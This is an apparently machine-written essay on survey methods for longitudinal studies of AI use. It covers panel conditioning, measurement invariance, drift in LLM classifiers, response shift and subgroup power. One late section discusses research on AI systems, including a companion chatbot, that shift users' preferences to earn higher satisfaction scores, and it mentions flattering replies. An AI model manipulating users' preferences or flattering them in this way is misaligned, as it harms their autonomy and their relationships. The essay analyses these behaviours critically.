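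Studies that assign daily tasks may create the habit they are trying to observe. In *Beyond Her* (2026), 102 people talked to their preferred AI companion every day for a week and completed three short mood surveys a day. All of them had used companions before, but some may not have done so daily until the study paid them to. If they still used the companion every day a month later, researchers couldn't tell whether the product or the assignment had formed the habit. To find out, they could randomly assign some people no task and compare both groups' use before the task begins and after payment ends.

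Researchers also need to give each group the same surveys. In Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, the group without AI did not receive the weekly surveys. Comparing the AI groups with each other is fair in this respect, but any difference between them and the group without AI could partly come from the AI groups answering questions about their social lives for three weeks.

Using an AI to conduct the interviews creates a further problem, because the interview itself exposes people to AI. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) tried an AI telephone interviewer on members of an American opinion panel. In a study of AI use, such an interviewer would have everyone talk to an AI, including people who had quit and people in a group meant to avoid it. A pleasant interview could also improve participants' opinion of AI just before they were asked about it. If the developer updated the interviewer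 between waves, its effect on the answers might also change. A human interviewer or a written questionnaire avoids these problems, although some people may be more willing to tell a machine about an embarrassing habit.

### Guessing what the researchers want

A demand effect occurs when people guess what a study is meant to find and answer or behave accordingly. Meng and colleagues, for example, note that museum staff may have told a team of AI researchers what they thought the team would value. Demand effects can occur in a single survey, but repeated surveys give people more chances to guess the study's purpose.

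Zhao and colleagues had their control group take a one-day break from AI partly to reduce demand effects. If only the treatment group had been asked to stop using AI, its members might have known that they were the ones expected to change. Both groups also answered the same surveys and daily questions.

This probably helped, but it can't have removed the problem completely. A request to give up AI for two weeks is much more noticeable than a request to give it up for one day, and people may have guessed that it was supposed to do them good. Participants also answered daily questions about how many people they had met and how long they had spent socialising, which could have prompted them to socialise in the time they used to spend on AI. If so, giving up AI without the surveys might have had a smaller effect on social life. Giving both groups the same surveys doesn't rule this out, because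 the questions may have affected people more when they had given up AI.

### Comparing the panel with new people

Researchers can estimate panel conditioning by adjusting for dropout and then comparing panel members with a refreshment sample of people answering for the first time.

Suppose that 1,000 users rate their dependence on an assistant from 0 to 100 in January, and the average is 50. In July, 600 of them answer again and average 40. Researchers also survey a fresh sample of people who were using the assistant in January, and they average 46. The panel members score 6 points lower, but some of this gap comes from who stayed. In January, the 600 had averaged 48, which was 2 points below the full panel. If they would still have been 2 points below everyone else in July, they would have averaged 44 without the earlier survey, so

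conditioning effect = 40 − (46 − 2) = −4.

Being surveyed in January seems to have lowered their answers by 4 points, but the researchers could have the same data even if the conditioning effect were zero. If people who became more dependent during the spring were more likely to leave, the people who stayed might have averaged 40 in July, 6 points below everyone else, even without the January survey.

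*Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples* calculates how much uncertainty remains if researchers assume nothing about why people leave. When 80% of a panel stays and scores follow a bell curve, the average conditioning effect could fall anywhere within a range of 0.70 standard deviations. By the same method, the range would be about 2.4 standard deviations for a panel that kept 28% of its members, as Anthropic's did. Adding more waves of the same panel doesn't narrow the range unless researchers assume something about how dropout at one wave relates to dropout at another.

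Halpern-Manners dealt with dropout differently in the General Social Survey. Of the people who first answered in 2008, he included only those who also answered in 2010, so both groups consisted of people willing to take part at least twice. In the assistant example, researchers would survey the fresh sample again the following January and use only the July answers of those who returned.

Comparing the original panel with the fresh sample works if the same kinds of people leave each group. It could fail if an unpopular update in March drove dissatisfied users out of the original panel, and nothing similar happened after July. The original panel would then have lost more dissatisfied users than the fresh sample, and the difference would look like conditioning.

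### Rotating panels

A rotating panel recruits new groups at regular intervals, and each group leaves after a fixed number of surveys. In the Current Population Survey, the source of the official US unemployment rate, households answer for four months, take eight months off and then answer for four more. In September 1995, according to Halpern-Manners, the unemployment rate among people in their first month was 8.6% higher than the rate for the whole sample. Part of such gaps may come from dropout rather than from being surveyed, and other large surveys have not shown the same pattern.

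Rotation is useful for measuring trends. If every wave contains the same mix of new and experienced participants, and conditioning affects them in the same way each time, it biases every wave's average by the same amount, so the change between waves is still right.

Estimating the conditioning effect itself is harder. Okubo (2026), in *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models*, shows that it runs into the same problem as age, period and cohort, because

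number of surveys taken = current wave − entry wave + 1.

Suppose people on their third survey rate an assistant 2 points lower than those on their first. Each survey may lower ratings by 1 point, or each new group of recruits may like the assistant 1 point more than the group before. Following both groups for longer doesn't separate these explanations. Researchers can separate them by assuming that every group represents the same population, but that assumption is doubtful for a product whose users change quickly. A sudden drop after the first survey that later levels off is easier to detect, as long as researchers recruit often enough and follow people for long enough.

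Conditioning can also distort estimates of an AI update's effect. Suppose a company gives each participant a new feature just before their third survey. If practice at answering surveys alone made people more critical between their first and second surveys, their ratings would start to fall before the feature arrived. An analyst might wrongly conclude that they had been reacting to news of it.

### Assigning surveys at random

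Randomly assigning how many surveys people receive avoids having to compare people who joined at different times. GESIS, ZPID and Utrecht University's *Mechanisms of Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Studies* varies both the gap between waves and how often the same questions appear. An AI study could survey a random third of its panel every month, another third every three months, and the rest only at the beginning and end. Any difference between the groups in the final survey would be evidence of conditioning.

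This is much better than comparing people who happened to answer different numbers of surveys, as *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024* did for an Austrian panel that had no independent fresh samples. People who complete 23 surveys are probably more conscientious than people who complete five, and might have given more careful answers from the start.

Extra surveys may drive people away, though. In the German experiment, people assigned to the weekly surveys were less likely to answer three of the regular ones. Researchers should therefore compare everyone they assigned to each schedule, and can calculate bounds for unequal dropout as in any other experiment.

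A Solomon four-group design tests whether a survey changes the effect of the treatment. Researchers randomly decide both who receives the treatment and who answers a survey beforehand. Everyone answers the survey at the end. Here are invented loneliness scores from a study of giving up AI:

| | Survey before and after | Survey after only |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up AI | 40 | 46 |
| Kept using AI | 46 | 48 |

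Giving up AI reduced loneliness by 6 points among people who answered the first survey, but by only 2 points among people who did not. Answering the first survey lowered the loneliness scores of people who kept using AI by 2 points, and the combination of the survey and giving up AI lowered scores by a further 4 points. An ordinary experiment that surveyed everyone at the start would have reported the 6-point effect, three times the effect on people who had not answered the first survey.

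Detecting a combined effect with this design takes about four times as many people as detecting a treatment effect of the same size. The design also tests only the surveys that researchers withhold from some groups. If all four groups answer daily questions during the experiment, for example, researchers can't isolate the effect of those questions.

An AI company could use its logs to check more cheaply whether being surveyed changes how much people use the AI. It could randomly choose some users to invite to a panel, then compare the total use of everyone invited with that of similar users it never contacted. Because the logs also cover people who ignore the invitation or later leave the panel, dropout from the surveys wouldn't distort this comparison. The logs wouldn't show whether the surveys had changed how lonely or capable people felt.

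## Whether the questions mean the same thing over time and across groups

People's answers can change between waves because the questions have come to mean something else, even if their lives haven't changed and earlier surveys haven't affected them. Someone who agreed in 2024 with the statement "I rely on AI" probably had a chatbot in mind. Two years later, the same words could also cover search results, suggestions in a word processor and software that carries out whole tasks. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way across waves or groups. Without it, researchers can't tell whether people have changed or are only interpreting the questions differently.

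### The factor model

Tests of invariance usually start from the factor model, which treats each answer as partly the result of a trait that researchers can't observe directly, such as a sense of capability:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error.

If the average person in the first wave has a trait score of zero, the intercept is that person's typical answer. The loading is how much the answer rises for each one-unit rise in the trait. The error covers everything else that affects the answer, such as carelessness. Each question has its own intercept and loading.

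Suppose a question about difficult work has an intercept of 4.0 and a loading of 0.8. If the average answer falls from 4.0 to 3.6, the trait may have fallen by half a unit, or the intercept may have fallen by 0.4. Answers to one question aren't enough to tell which happened, but answers to several can help, because a change in the trait affects all of them.

Here is an invented four-question scale. Every loading is 1, and people's sense of capability is exactly the same in March and September:

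| Question | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Learning new skills | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Taking on harder work | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Quality of work | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Working with others | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Average | 4.2 | 4.1 |

The intercept of the first question has fallen by 0.4, perhaps because people no longer count a skill as learned if they need AI to use it. This lowers the scale's average by 0.1, so a researcher who saw only the averages would report that people felt less capable. A real fall of 0.1 in the trait would have lowered all four answers by about 0.1.

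### Four levels of invariance

Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, defined invariance in terms of probability. People with the same level of the trait should be equally likely to give each answer, whatever their group or wave. Researchers usually test for this in steps, each of which adds a requirement to the one before:

| Level | What has to stay the same | What researchers can then compare |
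|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which trait | Only whether the questions group together in the same way |
| Metric | The loadings | How strongly the trait is related to other things, such as hours of use |
| Scalar | The intercepts | Average levels of the trait |
| Strict | The amount of error in each answer | The spread of raw scores and the correlations between them |

A claim that users became lonelier or less capable is about an average, so it needs scalar invariance. Metric invariance is enough for asking whether loneliness and chatbot use are as closely linked this year as last year, if researchers estimate the link with the factor model. If they use raw scores, an increase in measurement error can make the link look weaker than it was. For example, if the true correlation stays at 0.40 but the share of variation in loneliness scores that reflects real loneliness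 falls from 81% to 64%, the raw correlation will fall from 0.36 to 0.32.

Some common signs of a good questionnaire are weak evidence of invariance. Suh and colleagues asked the same questions about motives for using AI in all three waves. People's answers to related questions were consistent with one another, and their positions relative to other participants were stable, but both would still be true if everyone's answer to one question fell by 0.4 between waves. They also found that the questions grouped into the expected four motives in 2025, but a test in one wave can't establish invariance across waves. They would need scalar invariance to claim that people's motives had grown stronger, but not for their main analysis, which tested whether motives predicted later problems.

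### Testing for invariance

Researchers fit the factor model to all the waves together. They first let the loadings and intercepts differ between waves, then require equal loadings, and then equal intercepts as well. If one of these restrictions makes the model fit much worse, that level of invariance probably doesn't hold. In a panel, the model should also let the errors on a question correlate across waves, because someone who misreads it in March may well misread it again in September.

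The traditional test of whether the fit has worsened uses a chi-squared statistic, which grows with sample size. Suppose forcing three intercepts to be equal produces a statistic of 6 on average among 600 people, below the usual threshold of 7.8. With the same mismatch among 6,000 people, the statistic would average about 33. The test can therefore reject invariance because of a trivial difference in a large study and miss a serious one in a small study.

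Many researchers prefer fit indices that depend less on sample size. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with one in which the answers are all unrelated, with 1 indicating a perfect fit. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's complexity, with 0 indicating a perfect fit. Chen (2007), in *Sensitivity of Goodness of Fit Indexes to Lack of Measurement Invariance*, used simulations to set cut-offs. In samples of more than 300, a fall of at least 0.010 in CFI, together with a rise of at least 0.015 in RMSEA, suggests that invariance has failed. For smaller samples, Chen suggested cut-offs of 0.005 for CFI and 0.010 for RMSEA.

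Critics object that these cut-offs come from simulations of particular questionnaires and may not suit one with more questions or stronger loadings. Different indices can also disagree. When Suh and colleagues tested whether their questions separated emotional from practical uses of AI, the CFI was 0.915, which passes a common minimum of 0.90 for a single model, but the RMSEA was 0.148, far above a common maximum of 0.08. In *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, Putnick and Bornstein (2016) reviewed published invariance tests and found that studies reporting indices such as CFI tended to report higher levels of invariance, so the choice of criterion may affect the result.

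A fit index doesn't measure how much a failure of invariance distorts the result, which is a more serious problem for AI research. Many effects in AI studies are so small that a shift in wording could pass Chen's test and still account for much of the finding. Researchers should estimate the change in the trait twice, once with all the intercepts equal and once with the doubtful ones free to differ, and report both results.

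### Partial invariance and comparisons of many groups

If only one or two questions have changed, researchers can let the intercepts of those questions differ between waves and use the remaining questions to compare the waves. This is called partial invariance, and Putnick and Bornstein found it in about a third of the tests they reviewed. In the invented example, letting the intercept of the question about learning skills differ would correctly show that the trait had not changed.

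The data alone can't prove that this is the right question to free. They would fit equally well if people's sense of capability had really fallen by 0.4 and the other three questions had all become easier to agree with by the same amount. Most researchers would assume that one question had changed rather than three, which is sensible but could be wrong. If a new AI product made people feel better about their work in general but didn't help them learn, the learning question might be the only one that still worked as before. It helps to decide before seeing the results which questions are expected to keep their meaning.

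Exact equality is unrealistic when a study compares many groups. Users in 20 languages form 190 pairs of languages, and a four-question scale has four loadings and four intercepts to compare in each pair, for a total of 1,520 comparisons. Even if nothing differed, about 76 of these would appear significant by chance at the 5% level.

One alternative is approximate invariance, in which the model allows all the intercepts and loadings to differ slightly. Another is the alignment method (unrelated to AI alignment), which Asparouhov and Muthén (2014) introduced in *Multiple-Group Factor Analysis Alignment*. It chooses the groups' average trait levels so that most questions work nearly the same way in every group and a few differ a lot. This is reasonable if a few translations went wrong, but not if every question changed meaning a little between languages.

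Some people also agree with statements or choose high scores more readily than others, whatever the topic. 虎嗅网 reports that Anthropic adjusted for this tendency when it studied how deliberately people used AI. After the adjustment, deliberate use was still fairly clearly linked to self-knowledge and relationships, but its links to capability and life satisfaction weakened. Those two links may therefore have come partly from people who give high scores to everything.

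Respondents' tendency to agree with survey statements may also change between waves. In the Character.AI study by Zhang and colleagues, average scores on four positively worded wellbeing questions, such as "I feel good most of the time", were about 0.51 points lower at the second survey. Scores on two negatively worded questions, about loneliness and feeling bad, fell by only 0.14, assuming the published averages are scored so that higher is better. If the only change were that people became less inclined to agree, scores would fall on the positive questions and rise on the negative ones. The pattern would fit a fall of 0.32 in wellbeing combined with a shift of 0.18 in the tendency to agree. It could also come from dropout, since happier people were less likely to return. Comparing only the returners' answers in both waves would avoid the dropout problem.

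### The fall in Claude users' capability scores

The average capability score in Anthropic's study fell from 4.21 to 4.12. 虎嗅网 lists four statements behind the measure:

- people can take on bigger challenges than a year ago
- they keep building new knowledge and skills
- they are confident in the quality of their work
- they work well with others

Agreement with the statement about knowledge and skills fell the most, by 0.12 points.

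If the score is a plain average of the four statements, their ratings fell by 4 × 0.09 = 0.36 points in total. Ratings of the three statements that aren't about skills fell by 0.24 points in total, or 0.08 each on average. A change in how people read the statement about skills could therefore explain at most a third of the overall fall.

It isn't even clear that scores on this statement changed differently from scores on the others. The gap between its fall and the average fall of the others is 0.04 points. If the difference between each person's change on this statement and their average change on the others had a standard deviation of 0.7 across the 624 people, the margin of error on the gap would be about ±0.055. An equal fall on all four statements would then fit the data too.

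Two of the statements are about growth instead of current ability. Someone who learned a lot in 2025 and then levelled off might agree less that they can do more than a year ago, or that they keep learning, even if they are just as capable. Anthropic thinks people may have felt that they were improving more slowly. But no statement fell by more than 0.12, so these two can account for at most 0.24 of the 0.36-point fall. Even allowing for rounding, some of the fall must come from people's confidence in their work or in how well they work with others.

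To test this explanation, Anthropic could fit the factor model to the returning users' answers and free the intercepts of the two growth statements. If the trait still fell by a similar amount, slower growth would not explain the fall. The comparison would then depend on only two statements having kept their meaning. Anthropic would also need to test invariance between age groups before concluding that young users' capability fell faster. A 19-year-old student probably expects to take on bigger challenges every year, whereas a 60-year-old may be content to keep working at the same level, so the same answer could mean different things.

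No factor model can detect a shift that affects all four statements the way a change in the trait would. If people began to count what they can do with AI as their own ability, as Anthropic suspects, they might agree more with every statement. The model would record this as greater capability, and that apparent increase could hide a real loss of unaided skill.

A performance test can reveal such a loss. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People performed better while they had AI, but when they lost access after about ten minutes, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. The trials measured brief effects, so they can't show whether Claude users lost skills over six months. Finding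 that out would require testing users without AI in every wave.

### Changing the questions between waves

Sometimes researchers change the wording themselves. In their first survey, Zhang and colleagues asked Character.AI users to choose their main reason for using chatbots from companionship, entertainment, productivity and curiosity. Many people had several reasons, so the second survey asked them to rate each one separately. The new question is better, but the researchers acknowledge that answers to the two versions aren't directly comparable.

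Suppose someone would rate entertainment 6 out of 7 and companionship 5 in both years. The first survey lets them choose only one use, so they choose entertainment and the researchers record no companionship use. In the second survey, they give companionship a 5. They would appear to have started using the chatbot for companionship, even though their use hasn't changed. Researchers can still test whether people who chose companionship in the first survey rated it higher a year later than people who chose something else, but they can't tell whether companionship use has grown.

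Suh and colleagues changed a published scale of problematic ChatGPT use. They left out two of its eleven questions, which overlapped with others in their survey, and added one about becoming "fully absorbed". They offered five possible answers instead of four, and averaged the scores instead of adding them up. They warn that their results can't be compared with the original study's or with any published cut-off for problematic use.

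Such a comparison would be misleading. The average score per question was 1.62 in their study and 1.44 in the original one, which makes the new participants look worse off. But the added question was much easier to agree with than the others, with an average of about 2.4, and without it the new study's average is 1.53. The new study also used a longer answer scale. On its scale from 1 to 5, 1.53 is 13% of the way from the lowest score to the highest, while 1.44 is 15% of the way on the original scale from 1 to 4. By that measure the new participants had slightly fewer problems, although the two missing questions make even this comparison rough.

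These changes don't undermine the study's own finding. The team measured problematic use only once, so it did not compare it over time. Motives also still predicted problematic use when the researchers removed the added question. They did not compare frequency of AI use between waves, because that question had changed. In 2024 it covered five platforms, and the lowest answer was "once a day or never". In 2025 it covered thirteen, and the answers ranged from never to several times a day. Someone who had never used AI and someone who used it once a day would have given the same answer in 2024, so the 2024 answers can't be converted to the 2025 scale.

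Products change too quickly for a study to keep every question the same for years. A list of platforms from 2024 would miss much of what people use in 2026, but a general question such as "How much do you rely on AI?" leaves people to decide what counts as AI. Questions about a particular activity are probably safer. For example, researchers could ask people on how many days in the past week they had AI write something they would once have written themselves.

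A question about choice or control may become harder to interpret over time even if its wording stays the same. 虎嗅网 reports that the overall score for deliberate use of AI stayed about the same between March and September, but that people became less likely to agree that they controlled how much they used AI or that using it was a considered choice. They may have lost some self-control, or they may have encountered more AI in products that included it without asking them. Asking separately about AI that people open themselves and AI that appears unprompted would help distinguish these explanations.

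When a question has to change, researchers can ask both versions in the same wave. Zhang and colleagues could have given a random half of the returning users the old question about their main reason as well as the new ratings. They could then have checked whether companionship had become a more common answer to the old question, and how answers to the two versions correspond. Randomising the order would also have let them test whether answering one version affected answers to the other.

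### AI models that score text

Researchers increasingly use language models to turn conversations and written answers into numbers. Replacing the model between waves changes the measuring instrument, which can create a false trend or hide a real one. In its Economic Index report on the use of Claude in November 2025, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude questions about transcripts to estimate how complex people's tasks were and how often Claude succeeded. If a newer model rated the same tasks as less complex, people's tasks would seem to be getting simpler.

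The share of texts that a model flags depends on its errors as well as on the texts:

flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate.

Suppose that 60% of users treat a chatbot as a companion in both waves of a study. If researchers classify users in the first wave with a model that detects 80% of these users and wrongly flags 10% of the others, they will estimate 52%. If they switch in the second wave to a newer model that detects 95% and wrongly flags 20%, they will estimate 65%. Companionship would appear to rise by 13 percentage points entirely because the model changed.

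False alarms matter even more when the behaviour is rare. According to 虎嗅网, clearly flattering replies appeared in 8% of women's conversations with Claude in spring 2026 and 1% in September. The figures for men were 2.6% and 0.5%. Anthropic credits the fall partly to its work on making Claude less sycophantic. A new classifier could explain the whole fall among women only if it missed seven of every eight cases that the old one caught, or stopped raising false alarms in about 7% of conversations. Either would be a big change, so a real improvement is more likely. A fall from 8% to 7% would be much harder to trust unless the same classifier had scored both sets of conversations.

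Researchers can freeze the scoring model and its instructions for the whole study, or save the text and rescore every wave whenever they change either. Freezing may be impossible if a company retires the model, and saving text may conflict with privacy rules. If they can do neither, they can run the old and new models on the same conversations during an overlap period. They can also keep a set of human-labelled texts that they have permission to store, and score it with every new model.

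Using the same model to classify responses in every survey doesn't guarantee that the classifications mean the same thing over time, because people's writing may change. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to classify how users described their chatbots in both surveys. Two people also coded 30 of the descriptions and agreed with the model on 95.8% of the individual categories. That agreement is encouraging, but 30 descriptions are too few to show whether the model was equally accurate in both surveys.

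By this classification, more of the continuing users described companionship at the second survey than at the first. But the number who described more than one kind of use also rose, from 153 to 180, so people may just have written fuller answers. In a more detailed classification, "supportive companion" rose only from 40.2% to 42.3%, and "tool, assistant, and system" fell from 43.8% to 40.5%. The percentages for the main categories add up to nearly 100, so they seem to be shares of all descriptions rather than of people. Companionship therefore barely grew relative to everything else people mentioned, which weakens the evidence that many users had started to treat chatbots as company. A simple check would be to count only the first description each person gave in each survey.

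### When people's standards change

Health researchers have long known that seriously ill patients can rate their quality of life surprisingly highly. *Integrating Response Shift into Health-Related Quality of Life Research* (Sprangers and Schwartz, 1999) describes three ways the meaning of a self-rating can change, together called response shift.

Recalibration is a change in people's standards. Someone who has watched an AI produce a clear report in seconds may rate their own writing 3 out of 5 instead of 4, even though it is no worse. Reprioritisation is a change in how much weight people give to different parts of the same idea. They may stop caring how well they remember facts and care more about how well they spot an AI's mistakes. Reconceptualisation is a change in the idea itself, so that "being capable" comes to include getting good results from an AI. In the factor model, these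 three changes appear roughly as changes in intercepts, in loadings, and in which questions belong to the trait, respectively.

Recalibration can affect ratings of the AI as well. An assistant that hasn't changed since January may get lower ratings in December because its users have tried something better. The lower ratings are useful to a company worried about losing customers, but they don't show that the assistant serves people less well than it did in January.

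Researchers can't test for response shift with a single question. In Suh and colleagues' panel, the share of people reporting a mental health condition rose from 47% to 68% in about a year. Of the 114 participants, 25 reported a condition for the first time and only two no longer reported one. People's health may have worsened, or they may have become more likely to describe existing difficulties as a condition. Researchers can't tell which from the survey. They found no association between reporting a condition and either problematic use or the amount of AI use.

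Researchers can check for recalibration by asking people in September how capable they were in March. Suppose someone rated themselves 4.2 in March and 4.1 in September, but in September rates their March ability at only 3.8. By their September standard they have improved by 0.3 points, and their rating fell because their standard rose. However, people often misremember, and someone who believes AI has helped them may underestimate how capable they used to be.

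Anchoring vignettes don't depend on memory. At every wave, participants rate the same fictional person, such as Sam, who can build a working app with an AI assistant but can't write code without one. If the average rating of Sam's capability rises from 2.5 to 3.5, people have probably begun to count what someone can do with AI as part of their capability. This would directly test Anthropic's suggestion about the meaning of capability, as long as participants judge themselves by the same standard as Sam.

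Researchers shouldn't automatically remove response shift from their results. If the aim is to measure coding skill, a change in the standards people use to rate themselves is measurement error. But if a person adapts to a slower career and is sincerely more satisfied, the new standard is part of their satisfaction, and removing it would overrule their own view of their life.

### When the AI changes what people want

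An AI may itself cause people's standards to change. Suppose that someone starts using a companion chatbot that encourages them to stay at home and talk. Here is how they would rate their evenings out of 10:

| | Evening with friends | Evening with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| In January | 8 | 4 |
| In December | 3 | 9 |

By December, the person spends most evenings with the chatbot and rates those evenings 9, so a satisfaction survey would record a great success. By their January standards, they have replaced evenings they would rate 8 with evenings they would rate 4. Tests of invariance can't resolve this conflict, because the person may have understood the questions the same way and answered honestly both times.

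Some experimental evidence suggests that the design of an AI can change what people want. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people randomly given a relationship-seeking AI became keener on AI companionship than those given a relationship-avoiding one, even though they found the AI less appealing over time.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) present a mathematical model in which an AI's actions can change the preferences used to judge it. They show that existing training methods can reward a system for this kind of influence. In their example, a chatbot trained to maximise later satisfaction scores 9 if it changes the person and 8 if it leaves them with their friends. They also compare eight definitions of success and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious.

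Judging changes by people's original preferences would protect the chatbot user, but it would also count some good changes as bad. A pupil who hates mathematics in January may love it by December because of an AI tutor, but by the pupil's January preferences, a year of extra mathematics was a bad year. Requiring people to approve of a change by both their original and their later preferences would rule out the tutor as well as the chatbot.

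The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2019), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes taking a weighted average of what a person values at different times. With equal weights, evenings with the chatbot score 6.5 and evenings with friends 5.5. If the person's January values count for 60%, both score 6.0, and if they count for more, evenings with friends score higher. The method makes the disagreement explicit, but the answer depends on weights that researchers can't get from any survey. Equal weights also give an AI an incentive to make users prefer it very strongly.

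A comparison group can show how people's preferences would have changed without the AI. If people who never used the chatbot also came to prefer staying at home, the chatbot probably didn't cause the change. The comparison doesn't establish whether a change was good, since the tutor changed the pupil's preferences too. How the change came about also seems important. A pupil who comes to enjoy solving problems has a better claim to have developed their own preferences than someone whom a chatbot has flattered into avoiding their friends.

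Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue against treating preferences as the target of alignment. They propose that AI systems should meet standards that suit their social role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. Such standards might require an AI tutor to help pupils learn to work alone, or forbid an AI companion from discouraging friendships. Researchers could then check the AI's behaviour against the standards without choosing between what a user preferred in January and in December. But people would still disagree about the standards, and a user who was happy with a companion that broke them could reasonably ask why someone else's judgement should count for more.

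A longitudinal study can at least preserve the evidence needed for either view. Before people start using the AI, researchers can ask which changes in their lives they would welcome and which they would consider a loss. A year later, they can show participants those answers and ask whether they endorse what has changed. If the chatbot user reads that they once feared losing touch with their friends and decides they have made a mistake, their earlier and current judgements agree. If they still prefer the chatbot, researchers should report both judgements, because an average of the two would hide the disagreement.

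## Comparing groups of users

An assistant might help most of its users a little and harm a tenth of them. Researchers can find that tenth only if they decide which groups to compare and recruit enough people from each.

### Choosing the groups

Almost every survey asks about age, gender and education, so groups based on these are the easiest to define, but differences between them are harder to interpret. 虎嗅网 reports that in Anthropic's study of Claude users, 14% of women used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, compared with 36% of everyone else. A difference between women and men could therefore be a difference between people who program with AI and people who don't.

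Researchers should record which language people use with the assistant and how well they know it, because someone who writes in halting English may get worse answers than they would in their first language. Comparing average wellbeing scores across languages also requires scalar invariance. Without it, a difference caused by the survey's wording could be mistaken for a difference in wellbeing.

For disability, asking practical questions, such as whether someone uses a screen reader, is more useful than asking for a diagnosis. A single "disabled users" group would include both a blind programmer who relies on a screen reader and a dyslexic student who dictates messages, and a redesign could help one and shut out the other.

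Researchers can also group people by a need that might make an AI more useful or more risky, such as loneliness or weak maths skills. In the four-week ChatGPT experiment, according to the MIT Media Lab, people with a stronger tendency to become attached in relationships were more likely to fare badly, although this is a correlation. Needs usually vary by degree, so analysing each person's score is better than dividing people into "high" and "low" groups. Splitting normally distributed scores at the median loses about as much information as discarding a third of the participants.

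Users are hardest to group by how they use an AI, because the groups depend on how use is measured. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI once. 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Of the 237 people who shared their chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classified as companionship.

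The definition of companionship use affected the results as well as the size of the group. When the researchers defined it by people's main reason for use, its link with low wellbeing was stronger among more intensive users (p = 0.014). They found no sign of this difference when they used people's descriptions instead (p = 0.93). A team that chose its definition after seeing both results could report whichever it preferred.

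### Fixing the groups at the start

Grouping users by what they do after the study begins can produce a difference between groups that the assistant didn't cause. Suppose that 1,000 people start using an assistant in January. By December, 500 of them have gained 5 points on a test of wellbeing and 500 have lost 5. People who do well tend to keep using the assistant, so 400 of those who gained points and 100 of those who lost them have become daily users. The daily users gained 3 points on average and the others lost 3. A company might conclude that the assistant helps people who use it daily, and encourage everyone else to use it more. But the average effect was zero, and daily use resulted from doing well rather than causing it.

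Researchers avoid this by grouping people by information from before the study, such as test scores, first language or, in Zhao and colleagues' ChatGPT deactivation experiment, account age.

People then move between groups, and updating the groups at each wave causes a different problem. Suppose that 100 beginners average 50 on a skills test and 100 experts average 80. Over the year, nobody's score changes, but the 40 best beginners, who average 65, come to count as experts:

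| | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 50 (100 people) | 40 (60 people) |
| Experts | 80 (100 people) | 76 (140 people) |

Both groups seem to have got worse. Keeping everyone in their January group correctly shows no change. If a company wants to know how the assistant serves people who are beginners in December, researchers should recruit new beginners then and compare them with the previous January's beginners. The researchers should state that they are comparing two different sets of people.

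Sometimes researchers want to study the move from one group to another, such as when people take up AI for the first time. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) applied a method called target trial emulation to three waves of an American survey. Analysts first write down the randomised trial they would have liked to run. They then take the people who would have qualified for it at a given wave, group them by what they were doing at that point, and only then look at their later outcomes. Someone who takes up AI later can enter a new comparison from that date. This method prevents the groups from depending on what happens later, but people who take up AI may still differ from people who don't.

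### How many people a comparison needs

An experiment with 500 people in two equal arms has an 80% chance of detecting an overall effect of about 0.25 standard deviations. Comparing the effect in one group with the effect in another is much harder. Each group contains only some of the participants, and subtracting one uncertain estimate from another adds their uncertainties together. If the two groups have n₁ and n₂ members, each split equally between the arms, then

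smallest detectable difference = 5.6 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

With 250 people in each group, the smallest difference between the groups' effects that the experiment could reliably detect is 0.50 standard deviations. With 50 in one group and 450 in the other, it is about 0.84. Few AI experiments have found an overall effect on wellbeing even a quarter that large, so an experiment of this size could detect that an AI affected a small minority differently only if the difference were very large.

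A study needs four times as many people to detect a difference in effect between two groups of equal size as to detect an overall effect of the same size. Differences between groups are often smaller than the overall effect, and if the difference is half the size of the overall effect, the study needs sixteen times as many people. Giving up AI assistants for two weeks reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations. To find out whether one half of users benefited by 0.10 more than the other half, researchers would need about 12,500 people. If loneliness before and after the break correlated at 0.8, adjusting for the earlier score would reduce that to about 4,500.

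A panel with no experimental arms can detect smaller differences between groups, because it doesn't split each group in two. With groups of 50 and 450 people, it could detect a difference of about 0.42 standard deviations in how much people changed, but it couldn't show that the AI was responsible.

Testing each group separately often misleads. 虎嗅网 reports that men in Anthropic's study who used Claude more for emotional support tended to rate their capability lower, while there was no clear link among women. But when Anthropic compared the two links directly, the difference between men and women was not statistically significant.

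### Oversampling and weighting

Researchers can improve the comparison without recruiting more people by oversampling, which means recruiting more of a small group than its share of the population. Suppose that 10% of an assistant's users rely on a screen reader, and a team can afford an experiment with 500 people:

| Screen-reader users in the sample | Smallest detectable difference between groups | Overall estimate is as precise as one from an ordinary sample of |
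|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.84 | 500 |
| 125 | 0.58 | 446 |
| 250 | 0.50 | 305 |

Raising the number from 50 to 125 gives most of the improvement and reduces overall precision only a little. Raising it further to 250 reduces precision much more and adds less improvement, so moderate oversampling is usually the better choice unless the comparison is the main purpose of the study.

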